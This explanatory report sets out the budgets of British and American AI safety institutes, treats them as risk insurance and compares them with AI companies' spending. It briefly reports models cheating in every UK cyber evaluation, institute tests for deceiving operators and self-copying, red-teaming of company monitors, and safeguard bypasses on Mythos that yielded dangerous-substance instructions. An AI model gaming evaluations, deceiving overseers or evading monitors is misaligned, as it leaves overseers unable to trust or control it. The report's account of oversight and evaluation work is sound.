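# Budgets and cost-effectiveness of government AI safety institutes as risk insurance

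## What are AI safety institutes, and in what sense are they insurance?

An AI safety institute is a government body with technical staff that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The institutes are small, and the worst harms they look for, such as an AI-aided biological attack or a catastrophic loss of human control over AI, have not happened. Funding one can be compared to paying an insurance premium, because the government pays now against a loss that may never come.

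The British and American bodies are the main examples, and both have changed their names. The UK institute opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government's page for it now lists it under the Cabinet Office, but its own website still lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The center has no permanent director and runs on about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI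 safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

### What the institutes do

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the UK institute's founding document, gave it three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies and researchers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The early tests were to cover whether a model could help people commit crimes or develop weapons, wider effects on society such as mass persuasion, how easily an attacker can get round a model's safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving a human operator or making copies of itself.

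Some of this testing happens before a model is released. In 2023, nine leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, according to the AI Safety Institute. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's computer networks. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

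Testing after release serves a different purpose. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, so governments want to know how soon these models will match the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This gap is roughly how long defenders of a hospital network, for example, have to prepare after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model.

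Some of the AI Security Institute's research examines whether tests can be trusted. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations. It also attacks AI companies' internal monitoring systems to find out what those systems fail to detect. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations.

Standards work is slower and involves more consultation. On 24 November 2026 the US center asked for public comments on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the difference a model makes to what a person can do, and laboratories that measure it in different ways cannot compare their results. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has promised the UK institute a large role in technical standards too.

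Institutes also advise ministers. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute stressed its uncertainty, but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. It also told Burnham there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham answered with four principles for an international agreement, including independent verification of how developers manage risk.

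### Who can stop a release

Neither the UK institute nor the US center can block the release of a model. The UK institute's founding paper ruled out any responsibility for release decisions and any certification of models as "safe". Three years later, the legal position is much the same. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists three gaps in the institute's position. It has no statutory right of access to models, it has no power to restrict or halt deployment, and there is no guarantee of action when the public testers and the company disagree about a model's safety.

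Access that depends on companies' goodwill can lapse. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished reviewing them. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the interruption lasted 17 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

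American arrangements are also voluntary. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for evaluating advanced models but did not disclose the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Associated Press report compares this with car safety, where the federal road safety agency crashes the cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards. The US center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and its officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could mute the center's findings, while others think that being closer to the President could bring it more money and attention.

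So an institute reduces risk mainly by informing someone else's decision. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, for example, one peer said that the UK institute had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and its sister model Fable 5 before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The peer added that Anthropic had launched the models anyway. The minister confirmed the testing and did not dispute the rest. By the time of the debate, both models were unavailable worldwide after an order from the US government, which had the legal power that the institute lacks. Nobody in the debate claimed that the British findings had prompted the order.

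A test makes people safer only if the testers find the problem and someone with power over the outcome acts differently as a result. That may be the developer, a minister, or the manager of a water company who installs an update.

### Three ways to buy protection

Economists' terms for this come from *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972). The expected loss from a risk is the probability of a loss, *p*, multiplied by its size, *L*. Market insurance moves money from the years without a loss to the year with one, without changing *p* or *L*. Self-insurance reduces *L*, and self-protection reduces *p*. Businesses often use "self-insurance" differently, to mean setting money aside to cover their own losses.

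For example, a house worth £300,000 with a one in 1,000 chance of burning down each year has an expected loss of £300 a year. A fire policy is market insurance, which compensates the owner after a fire but doesn't make fires less likely or less damaging. A sprinkler system is self-insurance. If it halves the damage, the expected loss falls to £150 a year. New wiring is self-protection. If it halves the chance of a fire, the expected loss also falls to £150 a year.

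The sprinkler and the new wiring have the same expected value, but they leave the owner with different losses after a fire. The owner with sprinklers loses £150,000, while the owner with new wiring loses the full £300,000 plus the electrician's bill. Self-protection, such as the wiring, doesn't reduce the loss if a fire happens anyway, so it is less like ordinary insurance than the sprinkler is.

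An AI safety institute is insurance in the sense that it can make a disaster less likely, which is self-protection, or less damaging, which is self-insurance. It is not market insurance, because it pays no claims. When its testers find a weakness in a model's safeguards and the developer fixes it before launch, that is self-protection. When it helps the National Cyber Security Centre write guidance on preparing computer defences for frontier AI, as the minister told the Lords it had, the work is closer to self-insurance, because the dangerous model may still arrive but does less damage. The classification depends on which event counts as the loss. If the loss is a successful attack on a hospital, the same guidance is self-protection, because it makes the attack less likely to succeed.

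Economists already apply these ideas to governments. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) uses the distinction to study the protection that countries buy for their own security.

### Why the comparison appeals

Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of the House of Commons, points out that people disagree about what the risks of AI are and how likely they are. They can still agree to fund people who could recognise a coming catastrophe, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. In the same spirit, the founding paper gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

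Governments also have a practical reason to fund an institute early, because skilled testers, working tools and the trust of AI companies take years to build up. A government that waits for proof of danger will have none of them when the proof arrives. Economists call the value of being able to act later "option value". For example, the UK institute released its findings six days after the Mythos announcement, and no government could have hired a team, written the tests and negotiated access in that time.

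Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, cited the factory inspectorate as an older precedent. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This is a good argument for expertise inside government, but a weaker one for paying for it before the need is known, since by then the harm in the mills was plain to see and the inspectors had laws to enforce.

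How much the early purchase is worth depends on how hard it turns out to be to make AI safe. The institute will have added little if this is easy, because companies will manage without much help, or if it is so hard that no warning or advice could make a difference. Its value lies in the cases between, where the danger is real and someone who hears of it in time can still do something. A person who is unsure has reason to pay for that possibility. Someone certain of either extreme does not, and the word "insurance" should not persuade them. The institute also needs funding every year, because models change so fast that the Commons committee wants the UK's testing capability constantly refreshed.

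### Where the comparison fails

An insurance policy is a contract, so the policyholder can go to court if the insurer refuses a valid claim. Taxpayers who fund an institute have no such legal recourse, and the institute cannot demand the models it needs for its work. An institute also benefits people who did not fund it. When British testers find a flaw and an American company repairs it, users of that model everywhere gain, including those whose governments contributed nothing.

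An AI safety institute pays no compensation after a disaster, as its budget has already been spent. Money would be a poor remedy for the worst losses anyway. Cook and Graham extended the theory of insurance and protection to irreplaceable things, meaning those for which nothing on the market is a perfect substitute. Money cannot return a life, so preventing deaths has a value that no insurance policy could match.

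The main difficulty in setting a budget is the lack of actuarial data. Fire insurers price policies from decades of claims on similar houses, but there are no comparable records of AI catastrophes from which to estimate *p* and *L*, and no set of countries with and without institutes in which to compare the damage. Estimates of an institute's insurance value must therefore start from judgement, and two careful people can arrive at very different premiums.

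### Cost-effectiveness and the counterfactual

The cost-effectiveness of a safety institute is how much risk it removes per pound spent. The average effect is the total benefit divided by the total budget, while the marginal effect is the benefit the next pound adds. The two can differ widely. Suppose an institute spends £60 million a year and finds 12 serious flaws, an average of £5 million per flaw. With another £5 million, it might find three more if it is limited by a shortage of testers, or none if it is limited by access to models. A minister needs the average to decide whether to close the institute and the marginal figure to decide whether to enlarge it.

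Both depend on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the institute or without the extra money. For example, if Anthropic's own staff would have found the weaknesses in Fable 5 a week later, the institute contributed a week's warning, but if nobody else would have looked, it contributed the whole discovery. When a disaster doesn't happen, there may be nothing to examine, just as the owner of a house that never burns can't tell whether the new wiring was the reason.

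## How much do governments spend on AI safety institutes?

The UK institute has a planned budget of £60 million a year, and the US center has up to $10 million. The British budget is about $80 million, or eight times the American one, at the October 2026 exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Both figures may soon change, because the British government has promised its institute another £120 million and the White House has asked Congress to more than double the center's funding.

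Britain's financial year runs from April to March. The American fiscal year starts in October and is named after the year it ends in, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

### The British budget

In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and turned into the institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the taskforce the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI, and said Britain was investing more than any other nation. The £100 million was start-up money for a team that was also meant to help Britain build and adopt AI, so it isn't directly comparable to an annual budget for safety testing.

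In April 2025, DSIT allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26, about 0.5% of the department's £13.9 billion research budget (DSIT, 2025).

Two months later, the Treasury gave the institute £240 million in its Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money was part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, which also included up to £500 million for a new unit to support British AI companies.

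In October 2025, DSIT published research plans that allocated the institute £60 million in each of the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). That is £6 million a year less than in 2025/26, a cut of 9% before inflation. DSIT said in a footnote that the funding reflects planned activity to "maintain current operations", but gave no reason for the cut. Some of the 2025/26 money may have been for one-off costs, in which case the same work could continue with less funding.

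A flat budget also buys less each year as prices rise. If inflation ran at 2%, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16% less than the institute had that year.

Seven of the nine organisations and programmes in DSIT's research budget table were to have more money in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, before adjusting for inflation. The exceptions were the institute and Britain's contribution to EU research programmes. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which pays for high-risk research, was to rise from £184 million to £400 million. So a year before the October 2026 announcement, the government was planning for an institute of roughly constant size, although it expected AI to keep advancing.

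All of these figures are planned spending. DSIT says its figures are a guide and will not necessarily match what it records at the end of the year. It can move money between years and take it from programmes that underspend, so the institute may have spent more or less than £66 million in 2025/26.

### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The extra money equals two years of the institute's existing budget.

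The £120 million would add £60 million a year if spread over two years, or £30 million a year if spread over four. When the Treasury announced the money, it did not say how many years it would cover, although it described another item in the same package, on how AI will change jobs, as £10 million per year. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), a City AM report on Budget day, also gives the £120 million as a single sum.

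The one clue to the timetable for the institute's funding is weak. Reuters reported an extra £23 million for research on the economic effects of AI. If this is the same item as the £10 million a year for studying jobs, it would last a little over two years. But the institute's money could follow a different timetable, so any new annual total would be a guess. The yearly plans could also change again, because HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) looks ahead to a ten-year plan and another spending review.

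Most of the package is for other bodies. Reuters put the total at around £600 million ($800 million), and the largest part was £165 million for biosecurity. Another £130 million was for two cyber defence projects, one that uses AI to strengthen the country's defences and one that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Some of the rest, such as £18 million for a chip design academy, has little to do with safety.

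By Budget day the total had passed £700 million. Koopman's list now included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. The unit's work overlaps with the institute's research on loss of control, but its funding is separate. The list also included £24 million to improve cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools.

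The institute's £120 million is about a sixth of the total. Reuters' headline figure of $800 million for Britain can't be directly compared with the American center's $10 million to conclude that Britain spends 80 times as much, because the British figure covers a long list of projects with no common period and the American one is a single year's funding for one small office.

### The American budget

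An authorization from Congress permits a programme and suggests a level of funding, but the money comes from a separate law, called an appropriation. A law could authorize $100 million for the center, but the center would receive none of it unless an appropriation followed. Even then, the money is not spent immediately. NIST's budget timeline shows that its plan for using the fiscal 2026 money went to the executive branch for review after the appropriation became law.

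Congress first allowed the center up to $10 million in its fiscal 2024 spending law, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute. Congress again appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). These amounts are ceilings, so the center could receive less.

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the center. These figures come from a letter to House appropriators in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations asked for more. ABC News reported that OpenAI, whose models the center might test, has also urged policymakers to increase the center's funding.

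The administration's request for fiscal 2027 was larger. In their presentation *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026), two NIST officials, showed the center's funding rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. They did not explain why they started from $11.0 million when Congress had provided up to $10 million. The additional $17 million was the entire increase NIST requested for AI. It would fund work that included the security of commercial AI systems and the analysis of Chinese models.

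The same request would have cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The center's budget would have grown while the agency's shrank, with the cuts falling on other laboratories.

Congress may not follow the request. The White House wanted to end a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers, but the House version of the 2027 budget kept it. The House version included $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the request. Gates and Szakal gave no House figure for the center, and readers can't work one out from the laboratory total, because the House could fund the center's increase in full or drop it without changing that total. When they spoke on 16 June, the House and Senate were still working on their versions. On 8 November, more than a month into fiscal 2027, ABC News still reported the center's allocation as $10 million a year.

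A separate bill, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026, would establish the center in law. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed authorizing $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. The annual amount is less than the $28 million the administration had requested for 2027.

Obernolte offered an amendment to raise his own bill's figure to $100 million a year, arguing that the center would have too many responsibilities for $20 million, and then withdrew it. He acknowledged that it was not yet possible to know how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want the question to delay the bill. Obernolte offered and withdrew a second amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, again saying that the right number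 was not yet clear.

The range from $20 million to $100 million is wide, and the sponsor's admission suggests that neither figure came from a detailed cost estimate. The members seem to have agreed on the direction and postponed deciding the amount.

The table puts the main British and American sums side by side. None of them is a record of money spent.

| Sum | Period | Status | Dollars per year |
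|---|---|---|---|
| UK: £100 million | From 2023 | Announced as start-up funding | No annual figure |
| UK: £66 million | 2025/26 | Allocated | $88 million |
| UK: £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned, at £60 million a year | $80 million |
| UK: £120 million | No period in the announcement | Announced as additional money | Unknown |
| US: up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriated | Up to $10 million |
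| US: $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | $28 million |
| US: $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | In an authorization bill that a House committee approved | $20 million |
| US: $100 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | In an amendment that its sponsor withdrew | $100 million |

### How far ahead is Britain?

ABC News's one-eighth ratio matches an American figure of $10 million and a British figure of £60 million. It leaves out the £120 million, although this was announced in October, two weeks before the report. Once the money arrives, the British lead will grow unless the American budget grows too.

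Small changes in the inputs do not change the ratio much. It falls to 7.3 with NIST's figure of $11.0 million for the center. It rises to 8.8 with the £66 million that Britain allocated for 2025/26, which overlaps with half of fiscal 2026. At $1.25 to the pound, it would be 7.5.

The choice of what to count matters far more. Britain's £60 million is only about one and a half times the $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. But a fair comparison would also count similar British work, including any AI research in the National Measurement System, which has a separate £131 million in DSIT's plans for 2026/27. Comparing the £240 million settlement with the $10 million exaggerates Britain's lead, at 32 to one, because it sets four years of spending against one.

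Congress could close much of the gap quickly. If it appropriated the $28 million that the administration requested, the ratio of the UK institute's budget to the American center's would fall to 2.9, before counting Britain's new funding. At $20 million, the ratio would be four. An appropriation of $100 million would give the American center a larger budget than the UK institute has now.

Britain budgets about 86p ($1.15) per person a year for its institute, roughly 40 times the American figure of three cents, partly because the United States has about five times as many people. Spending per person is a reasonable measure of the burden on taxpayers, but total budgets are a better guide to what an institute can do, because testing a model costs the same however many people live in the country. Even Britain's larger total pays for only a modest organisation.

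### Other countries

In its 2024 federal budget, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. That averages C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million, which is close to the American center's budget even though Canada has a much smaller population. In late 2025, Australia announced A$29.9 million to set up its own institute.

Elsewhere, an institute's budget is harder to separate from that of the organisation around it. Singapore put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute two years later. That money was for research on digital trust in general, so counting it all as AI safety spending would overstate Singapore's effort. Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside existing public technology bodies, which can share buildings, managers and support staff with them. The European Union's AI Office enforces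 the EU's AI Act as well as evaluating models, so part of its budget pays for regulation, which neither the British nor the American figure includes.

### What the budgets leave out

An institute's budget can differ from what its work costs the public. Computing is a likely source of the difference. Britain's AI Research Resource provides publicly funded computing power for AI research, and DSIT's 2025/26 allocations list it in the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. The 2025 Spending Review included money to expand the resource's capacity twentyfold. If the institute's researchers use these machines, the £60 million leaves out part of what taxpayers spend on their work.

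The total can leave out staff in the same way. When another department lends an official to an institute and keeps paying the salary, the institute gets the official's work but its budget doesn't change. For example, the head of NIST is also the American center's acting director. NIST would presumably pay that salary with or without the center, but the center still gets some of the director's time. A few borrowed people could make a noticeable difference to a body with $10 million.

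Grants have the opposite effect, because they make an institute look larger than its own operation. The AI Security Institute has said that its work includes more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. In March 2025, for example, the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund under the institute for research on AI security. This money may fund valuable work, but it does not pay for the institute's own testers. If the £15 million were spread over three years, the institute would have £5 million a year less for its own operation. The ratio to the American center would then fall from eight to about 7.4, assuming the center makes no grants.

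Some of the grant money comes from companies through the Alignment Project, a fund the institute leads for research on making AI systems act as intended. In early 2026 the fund had over £27 million for some 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, and Microsoft and others also contributed. Adding the full £27 million to the institute's budget would count any public share twice, while excluding it would omit the private money the institute has attracted.

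The new AI Biosecurity Lab raises the problem on a larger scale. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit organisation with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab is separate from the UK institute, so none of this money belongs in the institute's budget. Including the full £300 million would add the equivalent of five years of the institute's existing funding.

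The £200 million is also not equivalent to cash. OpenAI's half consists of credits for computing and models, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic's half, which may be smaller because the company promised "up to" £100 million, also includes technical support. The lab can spend credits only on the company's own services, not on biologists' salaries or equipment from other suppliers. Credits may also cost the company less than their face value. If a company spends 50p to provide a service that it sells for £1, a £100 million credit costs it £50 million. Credits are still useful to a lab that would have bought the same services anyway, but they are worth less if it would have spent the money on something else.

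## How do institute budgets compare with AI companies' spending?

The UK institute's budget of about $80 million a year is roughly a third of the computing cost of one large training run, about 0.2% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a year, and 0.08% of the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. The US center's budget is $10 million, so each share is an eighth as large. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so these comparisons don't show that the institutes have too little money.

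### What a training run costs

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that studies the resources behind AI, estimated that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a frontier model, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Hardware means the specialised chips, the servers that hold them and the equipment that connects them. Because chips last longer than one training run, Epoch counted only the value they lost during each run.

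Another method prices the same run at what a cloud company would charge to rent the chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that this method gave figures about twice as high on average. According to the paper, rental prices probably overstate the true cost because developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. Two published figures for the same model can therefore differ by a factor of two without either being a mistake.

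When a company does not disclose its costs, researchers start from the amount of arithmetic in the run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

*cost = total operations ÷ (operations per chip-hour at top speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour*

In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model known to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The chip in Denain and Wu's calculation can do about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at top speed. At 25% utilisation, meaning the chip achieves a quarter of that speed in practice, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 112 million chip-hours, which cost about $225 million at $2 each. Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour plausible for the main part of training. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $120 million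 to $560 million.

Estimates for the newest models are just as rough. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the costliest run in Epoch's database up to July 2026, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 prices, counting hardware and energy but not staff. That is about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly a doubling every year. The 2024 paper's main estimate was slightly faster growth, of 2.4 times a year, which would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. Growth may have slowed a little, or the database may be missing expensive runs that companies haven't disclosed. The uncertainty for a single model can be even wider. Denain and Wu put the cost of Hailuo 02, a 2025 video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million.

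### Why the final run is only part of the cost

Before a company trains the model it will release, it runs smaller experiments, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never sells. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6%, or about $480 million, went to the final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5.

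Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. They disclosed their spending on research computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain figure for its Hailuo models, and falls to about 12% without them. Three companies are a small sample, but all of them spent most of the money on working out what to train.

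Spending has grown quickly since then. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). Documents for the company's planned share sale show that it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). It spent another $9.9 billion in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

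The figures for 2026 come from companies' accounts and commitments, so they are more reliable than estimates based on chip-hours. But Anthropic's total also includes computers used to serve customers, so it isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's $5 billion for research in 2024.

### The ratios

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Brookhart, Huang and Patel, in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (2026), also put it at about $100 billion in early July. The UK institute's budget of $80 million is 0.08% of that revenue, and the US center's budget of $10 million is 0.01%.

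| Company figure | Amount | UK institute ($80 million) | US center ($10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10²⁶ operations, at $2 per chip-hour | $225 million | 36% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | $480 million | 17% | 2.1% |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026, annualised | $40 billion | 0.2% | 0.025% |
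| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, July 2026 | $100 billion | 0.08% | 0.01% |

The British budget can look respectable at 36% or trivial at 0.08%, depending on which spending figure it is compared with. The 36% in the first row is itself uncertain, because the range of costs for that one run puts the British share anywhere from 14% to 67%.

Annualised revenue also makes the companies look larger than a full year's accounts would, because it extends a recent period's sales over twelve months and sales are rising fast. Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Sacra, and OpenAI's was $13.1 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The UK institute's budget is 0.45% of their combined 2025 revenue, more than five times the share in the table.

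### What a small ratio proves

The ratios have fallen mainly because the companies have grown. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The UK institute's $80 million budget fell from 0.27% of that revenue to 0.08%, although it could still pay for the same testers and tests.

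A budget for testing should depend on what testing costs. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and an institute then tests it on 10,000 tasks, using 100,000 tokens on each. The tests use a billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of the number used in training. Learning from a token also takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading or writing one, so the tests need about a 30,000th of the arithmetic. Chips usually work less efficiently when a model is answering than when it is training, but that makes the gap at most a few times smaller.

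If the developer then spent ten times as much on training the next model, the institute could still test it on the same 10,000 tasks. The tests would cost more if the new model was more expensive to run, but training cost is a poor guide to how much more. A model trained cheaply by copying a rival's methods could be as dangerous as the rival's model and take as much work to test.

Three other things push up the cost of testing. The first is the number of models. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the UK institute spent its whole £60 million on testing them all, it would have £2 million per model with 30 models and less than £300,000 with more than 200. It would not need to examine them all equally closely, since many would be well behind the best by 2030, but a model that can help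 someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out.

The number of staff an institute needs also depends on the range of risks it covers. Testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon reveals little about whether it will deceive its operator, and the two tests need different specialists. An institute that covers six risks instead of three may need twice as many teams, even if it tests the same number of models.

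The last is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. A model may fail a task because the task is beyond it, or because testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early. Repeated failures are stronger evidence that the model can't do the task, but each attempt costs money. How much effort testers should make depends on how hard a real attacker would try, and a hostile government might try for months.

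So the case for a larger budget has to rest on the work an institute is leaving undone. Britain plans to hold its institute's budget at £60 million a year while the number of models multiplies, and that is better evidence of a coming shortage than any percentage of OpenAI's revenue. A 0.1% levy on $100 billion of revenue would raise $100 million a year, enough to pay for both institutes, but this shows only that the industry could afford them.

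### Where the companies' size does matter

Institutes and AI companies need to hire some of the same people. In May 2026 Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The UK institute's budget equals the revenue from about six Anthropic employees, and the US center's is less than the revenue from one. Most of this revenue pays for computing rather than wages, but a company earning that much per employee can outbid a government for a researcher it wants, and as companies raise their offers, a fixed public budget buys less expertise.

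Chips are scarce too. Large cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even this would not meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the supply of AI output is growing three to four times a year while demand grows about ten times. Even Anthropic has had to buy at high prices. It spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, including $5 billion on short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's filing. An institute that needs thousands of chips for a few weeks would have to buy in the same market, unless it can use publicly owned machines.

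The gap matters most if an institute wants to repeat a company's large experiments. To find out whether a training method makes a large model deceptive, for example, it may have to train large models with and without that method. A single $225 million run would cost nearly three years of the UK institute's budget, or more than 22 years of the US center's. Even MiniMax, a far smaller company than OpenAI, spent $141 million on research computing, well above the UK institute's entire budget.

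Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. In his model, the rate of progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so the same researchers with a hundredth of the computing would progress at about an eighth of the original rate (0.01^0.45). The formula describes research on making AI more capable, and an institute would probably lose less, because much of its work is testing finished models or experimenting on small ones. Still, extra researchers would achieve little on a question that only a large experiment can answer.

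### What companies spend on their own safety work

No leading AI company appears to publish its total safety spending in dollars. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI itself used about 12%.

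Anthropic has not said how many dollars the 6% represents. It would match the UK institute's $80 million budget if Anthropic spent $1.3 billion a year on research computing, which is only about 3% of its annualised bill for computing and infrastructure. If research took a quarter of that bill, safety computing would cost about $600 million a year, excluding safety researchers' pay. That is more than seven times the institute's budget.

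The percentage is a limited measure of effort. It covers one week, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company also cautioned that the share doesn't measure total effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models. A team of 100 people studying a model's reasoning might use few chips and still be a serious investment. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these, which would make them easier to trust.

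Published research is a poor substitute for such figures. The online post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to estimate safety's share of the companies' research from what they publish. One commenter objected that companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable, and that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of unrelated science. Leaving out capabilities work makes a company's safety share look too high, while including unrelated science makes it look too low.

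Even if Anthropic spends several times the UK institute's budget on safety, a government has reason to fund its own testing, partly because Anthropic has a product to sell and chooses what its researchers examine and how much of their work to publish. A public tester can check the company's conclusions and compare its models with those of competitors. But the more thoroughly a company already looks for a particular danger, the less an institute adds by looking for it too, so public money achieves more when it is spent on dangers that companies neglect and on testing models from the companies that spend least on safety.

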